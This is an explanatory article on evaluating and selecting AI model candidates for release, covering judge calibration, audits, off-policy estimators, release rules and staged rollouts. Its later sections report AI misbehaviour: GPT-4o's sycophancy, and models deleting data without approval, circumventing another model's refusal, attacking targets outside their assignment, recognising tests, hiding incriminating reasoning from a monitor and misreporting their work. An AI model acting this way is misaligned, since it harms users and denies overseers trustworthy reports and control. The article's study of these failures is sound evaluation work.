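The table shows the share of system pairs that each method ranked correctly and how often it identified the best of the five.

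| Method | Pairs in the right order | Best system identified |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 90.9% | 79.6% |
| Calibrated scores | 91.8% | 84.1% |
| Calibrated scores, with length | 94.4% | 89.5% |
| Doubly robust with stabilised weights, with length | 94.1% | 87.7% |
| Importance weighting, self-normalised | 38.3% | 8.7% |
| Importance weighting, calibrated and stabilised | 47.1% | 19.0% |

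Raw scores ranked the systems well, but their 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value because they accounted for sampling error and not for the judge's bias. The ranking can still be mostly right, since a constant bias shifts every system's score by the same amount. Adding the mean residual and refitting the calibration on 2,000 resampled datasets produced intervals that contained the true value about 95% of the time.

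Comparing the benchmark's systems is easier than choosing among sibling candidates. Four of the ten pairs include the deliberately bad system, so a method that could detect only that system and chose at random on the other six pairs would score 70% on average. The remaining systems differ in size, prompt or seed, not in how heavily they were trained against the judge.

Labelling 5% of the base system's answers at the full sample size, roughly 250 labels, ordered 99% of pairs correctly. This cost a fourteenth as much as labelling all the answers from all five systems, excluding the cost of auditing each system. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per audit, so auditing the four other systems would take 200 to 800 labels, which could easily exceed the 250 used for calibration.

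Importance weighting did worse than guessing, and smoothing the weights barely helped. For the three systems that differed from the base in more than the seed, smoothing raised the ESS from under 1% of the sample to between 82% and 95%. The smoothed method still ordered only 47% of pairs correctly. A high ESS means that the weights are even, but the old model may still have written few answers like the new one's. The paper gives a lower limit for the standard error:

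$$\text{SE}\;\ge\;\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt\beta}\cdot\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$$

In this formula, α is the share of the new model's answers that fall in a given region, and β is the old model's share. σ is the smallest label noise in that region, and χ² measures how differently the two models spread their answers within it. For each new model's typical region, α was 0.9 and β ranged from 0.19 to 0.49. Landesberg and Narayan report that poor overlap inflated the standard error by a factor of 24 to 61. The term α/√β accounts for a factor of only 1.3 to 2.1, so by this formula most of the inflation comes from how differently the models spread their answers within the region.

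The researchers also got unreliable probabilities from the model provider, which made things worse. Even for identical models the probabilities were wrong: the copy with a different seed should have had an ESS of 100% before smoothing, but it had 26%.

### Auditing each candidate

A calibration fitted to one model's answers may be wrong for another's. The audit in *Causal Judge Evaluation* tests this by labelling a small random sample of each candidate's answers and checking whether their mean residual differs from zero by more than chance:

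$$z=\frac{\text{mean residual}}{\text{standard deviation of the residuals}/\sqrt n}$$

Landesberg and Narayan tested four systems, so they divided the usual 5% error rate by four. The copy, the system with a new prompt and the larger model all passed. The deliberately unhelpful system failed. Its mean residual was −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means the calibrated judge overrated it, though not by enough to change its rank.

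Nobody would have deployed that system, so catching it is weak evidence that the audit can find subtle problems. A smaller test on programming tasks is closer to what a developer faces. In that test, GPT-4o mini overrated its own code (mean residual −0.065, p = 0.006). A candidate could be overrated in a similar way if it was trained against the same reward model that ranks it.

Passing the audit doesn't show that the error is zero. With 100 labels and the running example's standard deviation of 0.5, a 5% test would detect a true mean residual of −0.10 only about half the time. That error is as large as C's original lead over B. It is therefore safer to add each candidate's mean residual to its score and keep the margin of error, whether or not the residual passes a test.

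Landesberg and Narayan are more reluctant to use this correction. When a system fails, they prefer to recalibrate with its own labels or to report no absolute value for it, because adding the mean residual fixes only the mean. But choosing the candidate with the highest average quality requires only the mean.

Calibration also depends on the mix of good and bad answers in the labelled set. In a separate experiment on Arena preferences, about half of the test comparisons were wins. The calibrated estimate was 0.14 too low when 30% of the calibration comparisons were wins, and 0.14 too high when 70% were. An older method that corrects for the judge's false positive and false negative rates stayed nearly unbiased, but it was much less precise than calibration when both sets had the same share of wins.

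### Weighting old residuals by similarity of meaning

Fresh labels aren't always available, and OTROPE is an attempt to make better use of old ones. It replaces the probability ratios with weights based on similarity of meaning, which also makes it usable when a provider doesn't reveal its model's probabilities. The method has four steps:

1. An embedding model encodes every prompt and response so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
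2. The method gives each labelled old response a weight of at least 0, with the weights adding up to 1. It chooses the weights that make the weighted old responses as close as possible to the candidate's responses. Closeness here is the *optimal transport* distance, the smallest total distance over which one would have to move weight to turn one set into the other.
3. A proxy scores all the responses, old and new.
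4. The estimate is the candidate's mean proxy score plus the weighted average of the old residuals.

Because the weights in step 2 are free to vary, in the exact solution each of the candidate's responses gives its whole share of the weight to the nearest labelled response. The researchers use a smoothed version that spreads each share over several nearby labelled responses.

Suppose 10% of the incumbent's labelled answers are confident lists with a mean residual of −0.5, and the other 90% have a mean residual of zero. The plain average residual is −0.05. If 60% of a candidate's answers are closest to the lists, the weighted average is −0.30, so this correction can change the ranking.

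Xiang and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value under two main conditions: the old responses must cover the full range of meanings in the candidate's responses, and the residual must vary smoothly with a response's meaning. Convergence can be very slow because part of the error shrinks like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of labels and d is roughly the number of independent ways in which the responses' meanings vary. With d = 10, halving that part takes about 1,000 times as many labels. The researchers therefore compress the embeddings first.

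They tested the method on human preferences from RewardBench 2 and Chatbot Arena, where a policy's value was its win rate against other models. The table shows the average error in the estimated win rate when the proxy was a weighted combination of small language-model judges. The last column shows the error for DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger judge, used without correction.

| Policy | Prediction-powered | Doubly robust | OTROPE | DeepSeek-V3.1 alone |
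|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human answers | 0.105 | 0.129 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.103 | 0.159 |
| GPT-4 | 0.086 | 0.088 | 0.049 | 0.153 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.075 | 0.065 | 0.010 | 0.228 |

OTROPE had the smallest error in every row, but its error varied a lot across the ten repetitions for the two RewardBench 2 policies in the first rows, with standard deviations of 0.046 and 0.077. With 800 labels for GPT-3.5 Turbo, its error was 0.045, compared with 0.077 for the doubly robust estimate. The comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1 favors the small judges, because they had human labels (1,600 in the first row) and DeepSeek-V3.1 did not.

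These experiments measure how accurately the method estimates one policy's value, not how well it chooses among candidates. An average error of 5 to 10 percentage points in the win rate could easily reverse the order of two sibling models. The smoothness condition is also doubtful for the errors that matter most. Two medical answers that differ only in the dose may be very close in meaning, even though one is right and the other dangerous. And when a candidate has learned a behaviour that no labelled answer shows, the method still uses the residual from the nearest labelled answer, however far away it is. OTROPE is therefore better suited to deciding which candidates should get new labels than to making the final choice.

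### Choosing which candidate to label next

Giving every candidate the same number of labels wastes some labels on candidates that have already fallen behind. In *Active Offline Policy Selection*, Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021) instead choose each test based on earlier results. They start with an easily obtained estimate of each policy's value and treat it as one noisy observation. A Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, combines these estimates with the test results. It assumes that policies that act alike have similar values, so testing one policy also changes the estimates for similar policies.

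The next policy to test is the one with the highest upper bound:

$$m(\pi)+\sqrt{\beta}\,s(\pi)$$

m and s are the current estimate and its standard deviation, and β sets how much uncertainty counts. At the end, the method recommends the policy with the highest estimate m. Uncertainty raises a policy's priority for testing here, whereas in the lower-bound rule it counts against choosing the policy.

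The researchers tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, four simulated robot tasks and three Atari games, with 50 to 200 candidate policies in each. It soon found better policies than could be found from the estimates alone. Within 100 trial runs on the simulated robot tasks, it more than halved the gap in value between the chosen policy and the best candidate. Increasing the number of candidates from 25 to 200 made little difference, because the larger set was about as diverse as the smaller one.

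They also tried parts of the method on 69 checkpoints of a policy for a real robot arm. They used the model to pick five for testing, and all five performed better than the previous best policy, by 1.6% to 5.0%.

Bad starting estimates are the main danger for language models. Some starting estimates in the control tasks ranked policies in nearly reverse order, and with 50 trial runs, ignoring them could work better. Proxy scores can also misrank candidates this way when the most heavily trained ones are the most overrated. Suppose the developer assumes an error of 0.3 in the proxy scores and a standard deviation of 0.5 for a single label. If C is estimated separately from the other candidates, its estimate starts at 0.70 and falls to about 0.12 after 100 labels that average 0.10. The high starting estimate hardly affects the final one, but it leads the developer to use early labels on C.

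A simple two-stage version is enough for three candidates. After 100 labels per candidate, C trails A by 0.27, with z ≈ 3.8. The developer can drop C and collect 300 more labels for each of A and B, for a total of 900 labels instead of 1,200. The developer should fix the stages beforehand, because testing after every few labels and stopping at the first significant gap produces too many false winners. The winner's corrected value will still tend to be slightly too high because of the optimizer's curse.

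The best way to choose which policies to test can also depend on how many can be tested. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, found that the ranking of selection methods changed with this number. When it was small, picking policies at random was sometimes competitive. Neither study used language models, so we don't know how many labels, if any, these methods would save with them.

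### What trusted labels can miss

An audit measures agreement with the trusted raters. If the experts and the reward model both overrate confident answers by 0.3, a candidate that sounds confident on every prompt has a mean residual of zero and a corrected value that is 0.3 too high. More labels from the same experts only narrow the margin of error around that wrong value. Landesberg and Narayan assume that the standard matches what stakeholders value and treat the choice of standard as a question of governance. Their benchmark may understate this problem because OpenAI made both the cheap judge and the standard, which may therefore share biases. For code, tests offer a standard less open to this kind of bias, but open-ended advice has no equivalent.

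The mean residual can also be zero because errors cancel. Suppose the reward model underrates a candidate's answers by 0.2 on half the prompts and overrates them by 0.2 on the other half. The candidate passes the audit, but if the prompts it is overrated on make up 70% of those after release, the mean residual becomes −0.08. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking residuals separately for subgroups and for ten bands of the score, but smaller groups give less precise results. With 400 labels split evenly into ten bands, each band's mean residual has a standard error of 0.08 instead of 0.025.

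Rare failures are even harder to find. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, and the experts rate it 10 points lower than a normal answer. These failures lower the candidate's average by only 0.01, much less than the audit's margin of error. A random sample of 400 answers has a 33% chance of containing at least one, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 labels.

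## From the best candidate to a release decision

The audit put A ahead of B by 0.12 with a standard error of 0.071, too uncertain to settle which is better. The developer also has to decide whether either is good enough to replace the incumbent, and the same 100 labels per candidate answer that question much more firmly. Each corrected value is already a lead over the incumbent, with a standard error of 0.05:

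| Candidate | Corrected lead | 95% interval | Interval allowing for three candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.47 | 0.25 to 0.49 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.13 to 0.37 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.20 | −0.02 to 0.22 |

The last column uses 2.39 standard errors, the union-bound penalty for three candidates. By the experts' standard, A and B both beat the incumbent, and C may not. A developer who held back both A and B until one was significantly better than the other would leave users with the incumbent, which is worse than either.

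### Releasing, holding or buying more labels

A simple release rule compares the expected losses from each decision. Let Δ be a candidate's true lead over the incumbent, m the estimate of that lead, s its standard error, and k the cost of switching models, in the same units. Without strong prior expectations, the developer can treat Δ as normal with mean m and standard deviation s. Releasing is a mistake if Δ turns out smaller than k, and holding is a mistake if Δ turns out larger. With z = (m − k)/s, the expected losses are

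$$L_{\text{release}} = s\big[\varphi(z) - z\,(1-\Phi(z))\big], \qquad L_{\text{hold}} = L_{\text{release}} + (m-k)$$

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The developer loses less by releasing whenever m exceeds k. In that case, L_release is also the most that further labels could be worth, because even perfect knowledge of Δ would only avoid that loss.

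Suppose C were the only candidate and k were 0.05. Then z = 1, and the expected loss is 0.004 from releasing C and 0.054 from holding it, so under the rule the developer would release C, despite a 16% chance that it isn't worth the switch. A developer who required the whole 95% interval to lie above k would hold C. When a candidate only just meets that requirement (z = 1.96), the expected loss from holding it is about 200 times the expected loss from releasing it, so the developer is acting as if a loss mattered about 200 times as much as an equal gain.

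The developer can use the same formula to decide whether to buy more labels before choosing between A and B. With m = 0.12, s = 0.071 and no switching cost, B has a 4.5% chance of being better, and the expected loss from choosing A is only 0.0013. More labels help only if they change the choice, and another 300 for each candidate would avoid about 0.0006 of that loss on average. If one point of quality over the life of the release is worth $10 million and a label costs $50, the 600 labels would cost $30,000 and have an expected benefit of about $6,000. Buying them would be worthwhile only if a point were worth more than about $50 million.

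Waiting for the labels can be a greater loss than the money spent on them. If the new model will serve for 26 weeks, a week's delay loses 1/26 of A's lead, or 0.014 points. That is about ten times the value of knowing the gap between A and B exactly. Unless there is reason to suspect a fault that the average doesn't show, the developer should release A and keep labelling afterwards if the labels still seem worthwhile.

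### When a rare failure outweighs a higher average

Suppose a candidate's rate of severe failures per response is higher than the incumbent's by p. Let H be the number of ordinary responses that would each have to be one point worse to do as much harm as one severe failure. The net value of releasing the candidate is then m − k − pH.

In another invented case, A gives a dangerous medical answer once in 10,000 responses, while B and the incumbent never do. If the developer judges one such answer to be as bad as 2,000 ordinary responses that are each a point worse, the expected harm is 0.2 points per response. A's lead over the incumbent then falls from 0.37 to 0.17, below B's lead, so B becomes the better choice. The same happens whenever the developer equates one dangerous answer with more than 1,200 of those ordinary responses. Quality ratings don't determine this number, so someone at the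 company has to decide how bad the failure would be.

The failure rate is also hard to establish, because a small random sample can miss a rare failure. If n sampled responses contain no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With H = 2,000, the developer would need about 50,000 responses without a failure to show that the expected harm is below A's lead of 0.12 over B.

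Developers therefore design tests to provoke the failure. They make some of these tests *blocking*, so that a candidate that fails one can't be released, whatever its average score. This amounts to setting H very high. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes many deliberately difficult tests and warns that error rates on its hardest conversations don't represent ordinary use. Such tests can show which candidate fails more readily, but the developer still has to estimate how often real users will create those conditions.

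OpenAI also estimated rare failures in more typical work. It had GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each write a new final turn for 54,218 past coding tasks from OpenAI staff, with another model simulating the tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval.

The monitor may miss a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's. It judges partly by a model's written reasoning, and in OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to write incriminating information there. If the monitor caught all of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 47% of Astra's, the two models' true rates would be equal.

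### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI later explained how the update got through its review.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse.

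OpenAI checked the candidate in four ways:

- Offline evaluations used fixed sets of questions to test mathematics, coding, chat and personality.
- Safety evaluations looked mainly for harm that a malicious user could cause, and also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model.
- An A/B test gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their clicks, preferences and usage with those for the old one.

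The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk and its published guidelines discouraged the behaviour.

OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' unease was enough to hold back a model with good scores. It launched the model, citing the positive signals from users. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people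 were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision. It promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability and a poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, let volunteers try models early.

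Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, explains why such a promise may be hard to keep. He estimates that a review like OpenAI's produces hundreds of signals, and says researchers are used to trusting measurements over impressions. Slightly odd models are common, and testers can struggle to say what is wrong with one. Lambert also infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the clicks and that GPT-4o overoptimised it. This is plausible, but OpenAI describes only a reward signal based on the clicks.

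### What a lower-bound rule would have caught

A lower-bound rule penalises only measured uncertainty, so it could have stopped the update if the A/B test had been too small to rule out luck, or if the reward models had given conflicting scores to the new model's responses. OpenAI did not blame either problem in its account of the update.

The account instead describes a bias that the training signal and the A/B test probably shared. Training on clicks rewarded agreeable answers, and the finished model was then judged partly by clicks. Suppose that flattery raises users' immediate approval by 0.3 but lowers the true value by 0.2. If the A/B test measures approval with a standard error of 0.01, the 95% interval runs from 0.28 to 0.32. The lower bound is well above zero, and testing more users would raise it toward 0.3.

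Lambert quotes John Schulman, who co-wrote the 2022 study of overoptimisation, as suggesting that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. The users who clicked did both of these things, in training and in the A/B test. Several reward models trained on their clicks would probably all have scored the update as better.

A worst-member rule across the main reward signal and the click-based reward might have helped. It would have kept the incumbent if the main signal had scored the update lower, even if the click-based reward had scored it higher. But the two signals measure different things, so a developer who lets either one block a release will also reject some good updates.

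An audit by experts would have worked only if they judged the right thing, and experts who rate single answers could miss an effect that builds up over many conversations. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

We can use Bayes' rule to estimate how much weight the testers' unease deserved. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of faulty updates and 15% of sound ones. Their unease then raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 31%. If 90% of sound updates but only 30% of faulty ones do well in an A/B test, a good result lowers the probability to 13%. If a shared bias lets 90% of faulty updates do well too, a good result is no evidence against a fault, and the probability stays at 31%.

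If a release has a 31% chance of being faulty, holding it is the better decision when a faulty release would do more than 2.25 times as much harm as a sound one would do good. At a 13% chance, the harm would have to be more than 6.75 times the good. Letting testers block a launch would also hold back sound updates, since 69% of the updates that made them uneasy in this example would be sound.

### Evaluations kept out of selection

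A new test for sycophancy helps a developer choose among candidates, but once it has been used that way, it is no longer an independent check on the winner. Scoring the winner again on fresh prompts removes the luck in its score but not the test's own errors, just as with a reward model.

The developer can keep a separate evaluation out of both training and selection, and run it once on the winning candidate. Its errors then can't have affected which candidate was selected. This evaluation works best if it measures quality differently from the one used for selection, so that the two don't share a bias.

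A reserved test gives less protection the more often the developer uses it. Suppose each unsafe candidate has an independent 10% chance of passing a safety test. If the developer tests one unsafe candidate after another until one passes, the chance of releasing an unsafe model is 41% within five attempts and 65% within ten. The developer should therefore set the pass mark in advance, count the attempts and replace the test after a few uses.

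OpenAI kept some of its tests of GPT-6 Astra out of training and wrote two of them after training had finished. One checked whether the model would try to get around a second model that had refused an action. Sol tried in 5% of runs and Astra in none. The other placed obstacles such as access errors in the model's way, and Sol tried to get around them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. These results are better evidence than scores on training tasks, but keeping a test out of training doesn't by itself make it independent, because a developer can still use it to choose among finished checkpoints.

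Two tests of whether a model stays within its assignment ranked Astra and Sol in opposite orders. In one of OpenAI's own tests, on very difficult hacking problems, Astra never attacked a planted target outside its assignment, while Sol attacked one in 55.4% of runs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a different simulation, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs, including attacks on open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out simulated attacks of this kind.

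Even an unused test can lose its value if the model recognises it as a test. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, found that Astra's reasoning included statements that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its short trial weren't substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. AISI couldn't tell how much Astra's suspicion that the environment was simulated had affected its actions.

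The version tested also matters. OpenAI's 2025 account describes a formal review that starts once the company has a candidate, so reviewers mainly judge whether that model is good enough. Yet the Astra card includes results from different versions. Apollo tested a "near-final" version, and the security company Gray Swan tested a checkpoint with safeguards switched on. A small amount of further training can add a rare but dangerous behavior, so a developer should repeat at least the blocking tests on the exact checkpoint it plans to release.

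### Staged rollout

A *staged rollout* gives the new model to a small share of users first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. It measures the model on real requests, including kinds that nobody thought to test, but the early users bear the risk.

Suppose a service answers 10 million requests a day, and a new model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 responses. If users report 5% of these answers, the first report comes after 20 dangerous answers on average, whatever the size of the rollout. This takes about two days at 1% of traffic and about half an hour at full traffic. Starting small mainly reduces the harm done after the first report. If the developer needs three days to confirm the problem and withdraw the model, users receive about 30 more dangerous answers at 1% of traffic and 3,000 at full traffic.

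A small stage also takes longer to reassure the developer. At 1% of traffic, the developer would have to wait six days for a 95% chance of at least one report. Meanwhile, the other 99% of users go without any improvement the new model offers. The best size for the first stage therefore depends on how quickly the developer can react and how bad the failure would be.

A rollout can reveal only what the developer measures. The A/B test of the GPT-4o update was an early stage of its rollout, and the results encouraged OpenAI to go ahead. Volunteers know that they are trying an unfinished model, while users in an A/B test may not. But volunteers may differ from other users, and they may be less likely to rely on the model for personal advice, where sycophancy was dangerous.

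OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in stages. Inside the company, the model had to pass blocking alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before more staff could use it as a coding agent. For the public release, OpenAI planned to give a group of testers the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities first, and then widen access for defensive work. This early access could also endanger people outside the test, because a tester could use the capabilities against them.

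### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

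The model had improved in other ways. Mint reports that it was less "lazy", or less likely to slack off when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions. A candidate can therefore be better at finishing tasks and still be unfit for release. Holding this one back was also less of a sacrifice because OpenAI already had a strong model in GPT-6 Astra, released only weeks earlier.

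The reports describe the model's behaviour but don't attribute it to an error in a reward model. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further with reinforcement learning.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the card by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Inaccurate reporting was one of OpenAI's reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, so its release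 standard evidently allows a new model to be somewhat worse than the incumbent even on a measure that helped block an earlier one.
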